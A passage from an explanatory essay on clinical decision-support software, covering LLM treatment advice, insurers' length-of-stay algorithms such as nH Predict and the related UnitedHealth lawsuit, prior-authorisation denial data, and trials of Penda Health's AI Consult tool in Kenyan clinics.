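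In the study, ChatGPT recommended the drug sorafenib for 670 patients with advanced cancer who received only supportive care. Some may have been too ill for it and others may have refused it, but the models didn't have this information, so their advice couldn't account for it. We can't tell from a low match rate how many of these recommendations were wrong.

### Software that asks the patient

Software can also prompt a doctor to fit care to the patient. *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022), the trial mentioned earlier, tested software that used fixed rules, not a language model. Before each of 452 visits to 39 clinicians in Chicago, the patient answered seven questions about difficulties such as taking medicines or getting to appointments. The software also searched the record for warning signs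 such as missed tests. In 177 randomly chosen visits, it showed the results in a box in the clinician's note and sometimes added an alert.

Clinicians asked about 59% of the warning signs with the software and 50% without it. Their plans took into account 58% of the relevant circumstances with the software and 50% without it. For example, a clinician who learns that a patient with diabetes can no longer see well enough to measure insulin can prescribe prefilled syringes.

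After about six months, 43% of the problems had improved in the software group and 49% in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. We wouldn't expect so small a change in the plans to help much. In Weiner's study of hidden recordings, problems improved 25 percentage points more often when the doctor had adapted the plan. Even if adapting the plan caused that whole difference, adapting about eight more plans in every 100 would lead to only about two more improvements. Patients in both groups also answered the questions beforehand, which may have prompted some in the comparison group to raise their difficulties themselves.

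Clinicians were much less likely to ask about a problem the patient had ticked on the questionnaire than about one the patient mentioned aloud. If Helen ticked a box to report that her husband wakes her at night, that would be better than an old note that nobody opens, but her doctor might still not ask about it.

A language model might help patients work out what they want before an appointment. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, a small 2026 study of people with a joint disease that begins in childhood, found early signs that such a tool helped them reflect on their preferences and prepare to talk to their doctors. Specialists found that most of its outputs acknowledged what patients had said acceptably, but agreement on the recommended treatment was low. The tool may therefore be more useful for preparing patients for the conversation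 than for recommending a treatment.

### A test with known right answers

Basu plans a larger experiment with 20 to 30 cases, repeated runs and clinicians who rate the advice without knowing which model produced it. The experiment needs many cases because GPT-5.2's default score differed by one point between the two cases Basu used. One group of clinicians could rate how intensive each plan is without seeing the patient's wishes. Another group could see the wishes and choose the more suitable of two plans, without knowing which plan the model had produced in response to those wishes.

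The experiment should include changes that ought to alter the advice and changes that ought not to. Let *R* be the share of relevant changes after which the model correctly changes its advice, and *T* the share of irrelevant changes after which it correctly keeps its advice the same. A simple overall score is:

***R* + *T* − 1**

A model that never changes its advice (*R* = 0, *T* = 1) scores 0, as does one that changes it every time (*R* = 1, *T* = 0). A model that responds correctly to 60% of the relevant changes and 90% of the irrelevant ones scores 0.5.

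Real patients could supply the right answers for judging the model's advice. Before a doctor recommends anything, researchers could ask people who are deciding about a preventive drug what is the smallest reduction in risk that would make it worth taking. A model given their answers should advise Maria and Joan differently about the same drug, but Joan's wealth should not change the advice she gets. The researchers could ask again some months later, because an answer that has changed by then is a poor standard for judging the model.

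Some versions should leave the decisive fact out of the case and reveal it only in answer to a question from the model. Otherwise a model could score well by responding to wishes that someone else had found out and written down, and nobody has done that for Helen.

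## Do systems built around money change who gets care?

Advice that fits a patient's wishes is of little use if nobody will pay for the treatment. Some decision-support systems deal with cost directly, by showing a doctor the price of a drug, estimating how many days of care an insurer will have to pay for, or sorting requests for approval. Whether these systems help the patient depends largely on whose costs they reduce.

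Suppose Helen breaks her hip, and her doctors want her to spend three weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy after a hospital stay. If her insurer refuses to pay, it saves the price of the stay but raises costs for others. The hospital may have to keep her in a bed while she appeals, often without extra payment. Helen may owe a daily charge for the extra hospital days, or she may go home, where somebody has to look after both her and her husband. By contrast, a cheaper drug that works equally well could save money for both Helen and the insurer.

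### Savings that patients share

Doctors often don't know what a drug will cost a patient, because the price depends on their insurance plan. Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Real-time Prescription Benefit Recommendations on Patient Out-of-Pocket Costs*, tested prescribing software at a large New York health system. When a doctor ordered a drug and the patient's plan offered a cheaper, suitable alternative, the software displayed the alternative and its price. The researchers randomly assigned medical practices to work with or without these prompts.

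When the software had an alternative to suggest, patients in the practices with prompts paid 11.2% less out of pocket, and 38.9% less for the most expensive classes of drug. Only about 4% of prescriptions qualified, so most patients would have noticed no difference. Doctors could ignore the prompts. The trial measured what patients paid, not their health, but patients who can afford their pills are more likely to take them.

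Insurers can also point to care that patients don't need. Ross and Herman (2023) severely criticize insurers in *Finalist*, the Pulitzer Prizes' collection of their reporting for the health news site STAT, but they accept that nursing homes made large profits for decades by keeping patients as long as possible. Some homes billed Medicare for care that was unnecessary or that they never gave. Many patients would also rather be at home, where their risk of infection is lower.

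Much of this argument concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run Medicare plans for a fixed government payment per member. An insurer that avoids paying for an unnecessary week in a nursing home can spend the money on other benefits or lower premiums, and can keep some of it as profit. It saves just as much by refusing to pay for a week that the patient needed.

### A predicted discharge date

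nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, the company behind it, manages such care for several insurers, and UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. A member of staff enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The program finds similar people in a database of six million earlier patients and produces an expected length of stay and a target discharge date.

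The software that Obermeyer's team studied used cost as a proxy for need. nH Predict uses how long earlier patients stayed, which has a similar weakness. Obermeyer told Ross and Herman that people leave nursing homes for reasons unrelated to their recovery, such as running out of money or having poor insurance. A program trained on their stays will predict that similar patients can leave just as early.

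Even an accurate average is also a poor limit for individual patients. Many need longer than average, and complications that appear in the second week can't influence a prediction made in the first. If the record shows only that Helen lives with her husband, the program may also wrongly count him as a source of help.

According to Ross and Herman, the algorithm estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day. She was in severe pain and couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge found the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

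Cases that reach reporters are likely to be among the worst, so they can't show how often such errors happen. The internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained are better evidence of how naviHealth managed its staff. In 2022 the company set case managers a goal of keeping stays within 3% of the algorithm's projections, and in 2023 it narrowed the goal to less than 1%. The goal applied to all of a manager's patients together. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 goal allowed them up to 101 days between them.

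Former employees told the reporters that they could lose their jobs for missing the goal. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company had fired her partly for missing it and partly for late paperwork. UnitedHealth denied that it encouraged staff to use the tool to refuse care. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% goal was one of several performance measures, that supervisors looked into why someone missed it, and that nobody applied it to individual patients.

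A goal set for a group of patients still affects individual patients. Suppose a manager has ten patients with a predicted stay of 17 days each, or 170 days in all, and her goal is to exceed that total by no more than 1.7 days. If one patient catches pneumonia and needs ten more days, the other nine must stay a combined 8.3 days less than predicted for her to meet the goal.

The goal would be hard to meet even if the predictions were right on average. One case manager in the STAT reporting had 27 patients. Suppose each had a predicted stay of 17 days, and actual needs varied around that figure with a standard deviation of eight days (an assumed value). The group's average would then have a standard error of 8 / √27, or about 1.5 days, while the 1% margin is 0.17 days. A manager who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would therefore miss the goal by chance about 46% of the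 time, or about 36% of the time with 300 patients.

The 2023 goal also counted short stays, including those of patients who soon returned to hospital. This gave managers some leeway, but it meant a patient's relapse could improve the managers' figures.

### The lawsuit

In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) describes the case as a proposed class action, meaning the families want to represent many other patients.

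The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of individual medical decisions. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), their lawyers claim that the company disciplined or fired employees who departed from the prediction, and that it stopped paying for most of the named patients' care within 8 to 19 days. The court hasn't established whether any of this is true.

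In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. It says coordinators refer a case to a medical director, who is a physician, if they can't tell whether Medicare's rules cover a stay. The company maintains that these physicians decide each case on Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict, and that the tool helps plan the patient's return home, for example by ensuring equipment is ordered in time. The company acknowledges that coordinators also use the tool to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies.

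On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, lists staff performance reviews, pay data for coordinators and medical directors, analyses of the nH Predict tool and the projected savings from buying naviHealth. Some records go back to January 2017. UnitedHealth had argued that records from before July 2019, when it began using the tool, were irrelevant. The judge disagreed because older records could show how policies and incentives changed.

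This ruling concerns access to evidence and doesn't decide who is right. The case was still at the evidence stage in September, when the *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota set a 14 October deadline for the plaintiffs to disclose their experts.

A verdict may also cover less than the public debate. The court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law takes precedence over them. The remaining claims are about whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A jury could find that it kept or broke that promise regardless of whether patients went home too early.

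### Refusals and reversals

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for prior authorisation of care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating parts of its reviews in the same years. In one internal test, an automated model made reviews faster and increased refusals. According to the minutes of a company committee, refusals increased because the model found evidence against approval that the first reviewers had missed. That explanation could be true. The Senate staff didn't establish how much of the overall rise came from software, and they considered the figures troubling whether people or programs were responsible.

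The findings about CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, more directly link money to the choice of what a model should optimise. CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and concluded that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases that the company thought it should refuse. CVS also gave lower priority to a plan for reducing prior authorisation because it would lose too much in savings.

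In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published two reports on prior authorization requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers two more intensive kinds of care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, presents these results alongside what traditional Medicare paid for an average stay in 2023.

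| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals reversed | Average payment per stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | $43,000 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | $24,000 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | $16,000 |

Insurers refused care more often where a stay cost more. We would expect this if they were trying to save money, but also if doctors often requested more intensive care than patients needed.

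The most quoted result, the 95% reversal rate, covers only refusals that someone appealed. Out of 1,000 requests for a skilled nursing facility, insurers refused 120. Patients or their doctors appealed about 22 of these refusals and won about 21. Nobody appealed the other 98. If every reversal means that the refusal was wrong, between about 21 and 114 of the 120 refusals were wrong. The lower figure assumes that all the unappealed refusals were right, and the higher one that they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the higher figure is unlikely, although patients who are too ill or confused to appeal may need the care most.

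A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer changed its mind about the patient either. KFF points out that an insurer that upholds its refusal must send the case to an independent reviewer, and that losing there harms the plan's public quality rating, so the insurer may prefer to give in. In that case, some of the reversed refusals would not have been medical errors, but some patients would have received care only because they appealed.

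NaviHealth processed half of the requests for skilled nursing facilities. It refused 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. When patients appealed NaviHealth's refusals, 97% were reversed. The published summary doesn't compare how ill each group's patients were.

These figures can't simply be blamed on nH Predict. They concern admission, whereas the lawsuit is mostly about when payment stopped. UnitedHealth says coordinators haven't used the tool for prior authorisation since May 2023, a year before the month the inspectors examined. But *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from the nursing homes' association LeadingAge, asserts that naviHealth uses an algorithm to determine both admission and length of stay.

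The company also says it doesn't use the tool for the two more intensive kinds of care. Yet Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that UnitedHealth refused 71% of requests for one of these, long-term care hospitals, compared with 42% among the 16 smaller insurers. If the company's account is accurate, an insurer can refuse most requests without this algorithm, and removing it wouldn't necessarily change much.

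Insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% from everyone else. LeadingAge reports that some insurers thought such patients might be too impaired to take part in daily therapy. That may be right for some of them, but it is a judgement about a group, and someone should have checked whether it was true of each patient.

In Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, a spokesperson for the insurers' association rejects the general criticism, saying the inspectors ignored wide variation in the cost and quality of nursing facilities. That variation is a good reason to review requests, but it doesn't explain why insurers reversed nearly every refusal that patients challenged.

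### How a target changes a clinician's decision

UnitedHealth argues in its defence that a physician makes every refusal. Even if that is true, the refusals can still follow the prediction, because other people decide which cases the physician sees and when.

The first way a predicted length of stay affects coverage is through the timing of reviews, since a patient can lose coverage only when someone reviews her case. Ross and Herman report that naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the projected date. A patient predicted to stay 15 days then faces a review around day 15, while one predicted to stay 30 days gets two more weeks before hers, even if both are recovering at the same speed.

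The coordinator then has to approve more days or refer the case to a physician. Let *p* be the chance, in her judgement, that the patient still needs the care. Let *h* be the harm of ending care that the patient needs, and *m* the waste of paying for care that she doesn't. Going over the target also has a personal cost for the coordinator, *c*. If a referral usually ends in refusal, approving more days is the better choice for her when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *m* + *c*, which means:

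***p* > (*m* + *c*) / (*h* + *m*)**

Suppose the coordinator thinks that ending necessary care is four times as bad as paying for an unnecessary stay, so *h* is 4 and *m* is 1. Without a target, *c* is 0 and she approves more days for anyone with at least a 20% chance of needing them. If missing the target matters to her as much as two unnecessary stays, *c* is 2 and the threshold rises to 60%. She would approve more days for a patient with a 50% chance of needing them if there were no target, but with the target she sends the case to the physician, even though her estimate of the patient's need is the same.

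This differs from automation bias, because a coordinator with a target to meet may examine the prediction, conclude that it is wrong and follow it anyway. Training her to recognise the software's errors would not help the patient in that case.

The physician could still correct the decision but may have little time to do so. UnitedHealth's filing lists 1,500 coordinators working on continued stays and about 122 medical directors for all types of review. Ross and Herman reported that when coordinators complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations to continue care, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told the reporters that the company trains its physicians to read every document and wasn't aware of the complaint.

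None of this proves that the physicians' decisions usually followed the algorithm. Measuring that would require each patient's predicted date, the date payment stopped, and the clinical notes from the days between. If payment tends to stop on the predicted date even though patients' notes show very different degrees of recovery, the prediction is determining the decision. The documents that the judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce might allow this analysis.

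Payment rules can influence care without any prediction. The Guardian reported in 2025 that UnitedHealth paid nursing homes bonuses for sending fewer residents to hospital. UnitedHealth sued for defamation, but a Delaware judge dismissed the case in July and found the reporting on "secret" bonuses "substantially true" (Becker's, *Judge dismisses UnitedHealth's defamation lawsuit against the Guardian*, 2026). The company maintains that its programmes prevent unnecessary and potentially harmful hospital stays. The Justice Department investigated the allegations and declined to pursue them. Such a bonus could affect a nurse deciding at night whether to call an ambulance, as a target affects a coordinator.

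### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to overuse, including steroid injections near the spine for pain, knee arthroscopy for arthritis and some skin substitutes for wounds.

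The software may support an approval, but a licensed clinician must make each refusal. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending their reviews avert. With a hypothetical share of 15%, a company would earn $150 by refusing a $1,000 injection and nothing by approving it. The clinician making the decision would therefore work for a company that earns more when she refuses. Medicare also adjusts the payments for performance on quality measures, which may offset some of this incentive. The size of the offset depends on whether those measures detect wrong refusals.

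The pilot has a better rationale than a general drive to cut costs. The procedures on its list have doubtful benefit for many patients, and some carry risks. A patient who avoids a useless knee operation is better off even if it was refused only to save money.

A research letter in JAMA in October 2026 reported early results from the pilot. Epidural steroid injections, the spinal injections on the list, fell by 15.0%, and the other listed services fell by 19.5%. The pilot therefore appears to have quickly changed who gets care. It is not known whether the procedures patients did not receive would have been appropriate.

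Refusals may account for only part of the fall. Some doctors may have stopped requesting a procedure because the paperwork took too long, and others may have become more selective. Suppose doctors in one area used to give 1,000 injections a year and now give 850. Medicare would save the same amount whether the 150 patients who go without are those least likely to benefit or those whose doctors had the least time to fill in forms.

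### When someone profits from more care

Money can also push software towards too much treatment. Practice Fusion gave doctors a free or inexpensive electronic health record and earned money from drug companies. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations by the US Justice Department. It admitted taking nearly $1 million from an opioid maker in return for building an alert about pain.

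The alert reminded doctors to assess a patient's pain and then offered treatment options that included long-acting opioids. The drug maker's marketing staff helped design it. Doctors saw the alert between 2016 and 2019, during an epidemic of opioid addiction, and could not have known who had paid for it. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty later in 2020 to charges that included its payments to Practice Fusion.

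This case needs fewer caveats than the nH Predict dispute because both companies admitted the payments. The alert needed only a few fixed rules, not advanced technology, because it looked like ordinary clinical advice and appeared while the doctor was deciding what to prescribe. The doctor still made the final decision, as UnitedHealth says physicians do with nH Predict.

A language model may recommend expensive care even if nobody has paid to make it do so. In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations in the Emergency Department*, Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024) gave notes from real emergency visits to two models and asked whether each patient needed admission, a scan or antibiotics. On average, GPT-4-turbo was 8 percentage points less accurate than a doctor in training, and GPT-3.5-turbo was 24 points less accurate. Both models were too cautious,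 recommending these services for many patients who hadn't needed them.

The researchers counted decisions and did not measure costs, and developers have since replaced both models. But the result shows how advice could raise costs without any commercial motive, since an unnecessary admission is expensive for the insurer and often for the patient. A fair cost comparison between a model and a physician would have to price both complete plans for the same patients and record what the additional tests found, because a cheaper plan may have missed something.

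An insurer could use such a result to justify instructing the model to recommend less care, and a doctor who saw only the advice couldn't tell whether the insurer was correcting for overcaution or trying to avoid paying.

### California's demand for individual assessment

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, limits how insurers use AI and other algorithms to review medical necessity. An insurer using such a tool must base its decision on the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not solely on group data. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, not the tool, may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

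Under this rule, payment could not stop on day 17 only because similar patients stayed 17 days. The reviewer would have to consider, for example, that Frances Walter couldn't dress herself and lived alone. People who think care must fit the individual have asked for much the same thing.

The law protects less well against the pressures described above. A physician can open the record, note two facts about the patient and make the decision that helps meet her employer's targets. To show that she never really assessed the patient, a regulator would have to compare many of her decisions with the records and the predictions.

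SB 1120 probably doesn't protect Medicare Advantage patients, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans, which is also why most of the claims in Minnesota failed. Medicare has a similar rule. Its February 2024 guidance allowed insurers to use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but not to end care based on that prediction alone. Insurers could dispute whether they relied on the prediction alone, since they can nearly always add another reason.

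### Following the patients who were refused

Refusal rates, reversals and savings are not enough to show whether insurers mostly refuse care that would have made no difference, or whether they refuse care that patients needed and few of those patients manage to appeal. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to follow the people who were refused, including those who never appealed.

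For patients leaving hospital, the important outcomes over the next 90 days are deaths, falls, returns to hospital, and whether the person can walk, wash and dress. When an insurer refuses coverage, researchers should also record who provided the care instead and who paid. Dolores Millam, another patient in Ross and Herman's reporting, stayed in her nursing home for about two months after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying, and left with a bill of almost $40,000. A study that measured only her leg's recovery would have missed that harm. A judge later ordered the insurer to pay in full.

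Researchers can study the effects of refusing care by comparing the patients of strict reviewers with those of lenient ones. If cases reach reviewers more or less at random, the two groups should be equally ill at the start, so any later difference would come from the reviewers' decisions. Comparing refused patients with approved ones would be misleading, because reviewers approve the sickest.

An insurer could also run a randomised trial in which coordinators and physicians see the predicted date for only half of the patients. Detecting a rise in returns to hospital from 20% to 23% would take about 2,900 patients in each group, which is feasible for a company that manages care for millions. The same trial could remove the length-of-stay goal for some teams, to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the goal.

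For WISeR, researchers could compare the six states with similar states outside the pilot, counting injections and asking patients about their pain and mobility. If people who went without an injection had no more pain, opioid use or surgery than similar people elsewhere, the pilot would have removed waste. Researchers should also report results separately for patients who live alone or care for someone else, since the average could look harmless even if these patients did badly.

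Most of the data needed to answer this question aren't public. The inspector general has recommended that Medicare regularly collect details of every request, including the contractor that handled it. KFF reports that Medicare is testing more detailed reporting in 2026 and expects to require it from 2027, though the data will take several years to appear. Those records would show who was refused, but researchers would still have to link them to what happened to each patient afterwards.

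## Do patients do better where these systems are used?

Older, rule-based systems helped more patients get the recommended care but did little to improve their measured health. A language model can comment on many more of a clinician's decisions than fixed rules can, so it might do more for patients. The best evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and treats everything from colds to chest pain, often without a doctor to consult.

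### How AI Consult checks a visit

Penda's software, AI Consult, comments on an officer's work during the visit. In the first version, officers had to click a button to ask for advice. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that officers used it in 21.7% of visits over eight months and might skip it when a case looked familiar. They could then miss an unusual problem in a patient who seemed ordinary.

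The second version runs automatically, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. When the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the drugs, the software sends GPT-4o what she has written so far, without the patient's name. It also sends a summary of relevant guidelines, details of Penda's clinics, and examples of serious and minor problems. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a box that she must acknowledge before going on, but she can then leave her plan unchanged.

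Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case from Vyonne Njeri, one of the officers, who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The alert led her to look into a finding that didn't fit a cold, though it didn't give her the diagnosis.

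AI Consult uses only what the officer types. In early tests, red alerts appeared very often because parts of the patient's history were missing. Korom and colleagues accept that it was reasonable to ask for these details, but Penda relaxed the threshold because officers would have had to change how they recorded histories too much. This probably made the alerts more bearable, but the history is also where a patient's work, money troubles or caring duties would appear.

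### Fewer errors in the records

The study of 39,849 visits that Hsu's team cited ran from January to April 2025. Penda gave the second version to about half of its officers, chosen at random within each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The 16% fall in diagnostic errors and 13% fall in treatment errors cover only the weeks after a one-month introduction.

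These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. These rates are high partly because of how the raters defined an error. The raters also often disagreed. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

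Random disagreement between raters is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one. A preference for fuller notes is a bigger problem because it could favour officers with the tool, whose notes were about 600 characters long by the end of the study, compared with 490 for those without it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

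Penda's managers had to work hard to get these results. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Managers then coached the officers and showed each one how often she left red alerts unresolved compared with her colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20%. Some of the remaining alerts may have been wrong. One officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after writing that the patient was vomiting everything.

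Eight days after the visit, Penda phoned patients to ask how they were, and about 38% answered. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. What patients do after a visit is also an imperfect guide to the quality of their care. Patients given drugs that the raters judged inappropriate were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

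### More failures, but a better adjusted result

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested almost the same tool in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research staff phoned patients after three days and again after 14, without knowing which group each patient was in.

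The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two physicians judged each possible failure, also without knowing the patient's group.

Treatment failed for more patients with the tool (102 of 4,693, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). Yet the trial's main result, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), favours the tool. Michigan Public reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

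The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't. These odds were 102 / 4,591 with the tool and 94 / 4,560 without it, which gives a crude odds ratio of 1.08, or 8% higher odds with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds were 23% lower with the tool.

The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose, for example, that one clinic serves sicker patients and most of its officers happen to have the tool.

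| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined rate is higher for patients treated with it because most of them were sicker to begin with.

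In the real trial, the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. Zimmerman, the largest, had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while Pipeline had 90 with it and 585 without. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the crude figures would make the tool look worse than it is. This explanation is plausible, but Agweyu and colleagues don't give it. A few officers with unusually many failures could have had a similar effect.

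The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model to separate the tool's effect from the effects of 16 clinics and 103 officers. The data included only 196 failures, fewer than two per officer. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped modestly or not at all.

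### Better notes and similar treatment

A panel of Kenyan family physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

The researchers found little change in the specific decisions they counted. Of patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. The groups also didn't differ clearly in the use of malaria drugs, the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, or the care of malnourished children. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost to run.

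One result favoured the officers without the tool, who judged 54% of the patients they assessed to be at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 50% for officers with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool may have recognised some of these patients as already having diabetes. The difference could also be due to chance, since the researchers compared many outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons. It probably mattered little in practice, because officers in both groups tested only 5–6% of the patients they had identified as at risk.

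The trial gives stronger evidence that notes improved than that decisions did. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the panel may sometimes have been rating text the model wrote. But the University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, titled its announcement of the trial *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

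Even if the decisions improved, we would not expect the trial to detect a benefit to patients. Suppose that every treatment failure results from an error, and that the tool prevents 13% of errors, as in the 2025 study. Failures would then fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17.5. Agweyu and colleagues had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall to 10. Detecting a fall to 17.5 would have required about 92,000 patients, or about 139,000 after allowing for the similarity between patients seen by the same officer. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, also gave Michigan Public a figure of about 139,000, though he may have calculated it differently.

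The assumption that every failure results from an error is generous, because many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the officer prescribes, and some get worse despite good treatment. The 2025 raters found treatment errors in about half of the visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered the phone felt better within eight days. Most of those errors therefore had no effect that a patient would notice in a week. Some errors, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, could matter later, but neither study followed patients long enough to find out.

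### A thousand red alerts

The panel in the trial also examined 1,000 red alerts and how officers responded to them. It rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered only 28.4% of the officers' decisions justified.

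That last figure includes decisions to follow the advice. If the panel approved all 195 decisions to follow it fully, it approved only 89 of the other 805, or 11%. If it approved none of the 195, it approved 284 of the 805, or 35%. So when officers departed from the advice, even partly, the panel thought they were wrong at least 65% of the time.

This looks like widespread under-reliance, but a panel reading records can't assess reasons that nobody wrote down. Suppose the tool recommends a blood test and the officer doesn't order it because the patient has told her he can't pay. If she doesn't record this, it will look to the panel as if she ignored good advice. Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, which leaves little time for written explanations.

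A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *j* be the share of departures that the panel considers justified, and *w* the share of officers' good reasons that appear in the record. If the panel recognises every good reason it can read and accepts no bad ones, the true share of justified departures is:

***j* / *w***

If the panel approved 11% of departures and officers wrote down half of their good reasons, 22% of departures were justified. If officers wrote down only a quarter, 44% were. The trial didn't measure how often officers recorded their good reasons, so the panel's figure could be nearly right or far too low.

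The panel and AI Consult relied on the same record, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation either. If the record leaves out a test the patient has already had elsewhere, the tool will recommend that test and the panel will fault the officer for not ordering it.

Still, it's unlikely that most of these officers had good reasons they never recorded. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier review by Agweyu's team of 1,469 visits with the tool's first version, found 118 in which a risk in the officer's first notes had disappeared after she used the tool. These cases show that officers make mistakes the tool can help them correct. Researchers could find out how many of the rejected alerts were right by asking officers for their reasons on the same day and checking a sample with the patients.

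### Physicians who saw the same patients

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested how much a language model can miss when it works from a health worker's notes. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each. The model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment. The physician later assessed the health worker's plans from before and after the model's advice, without knowing which was which.

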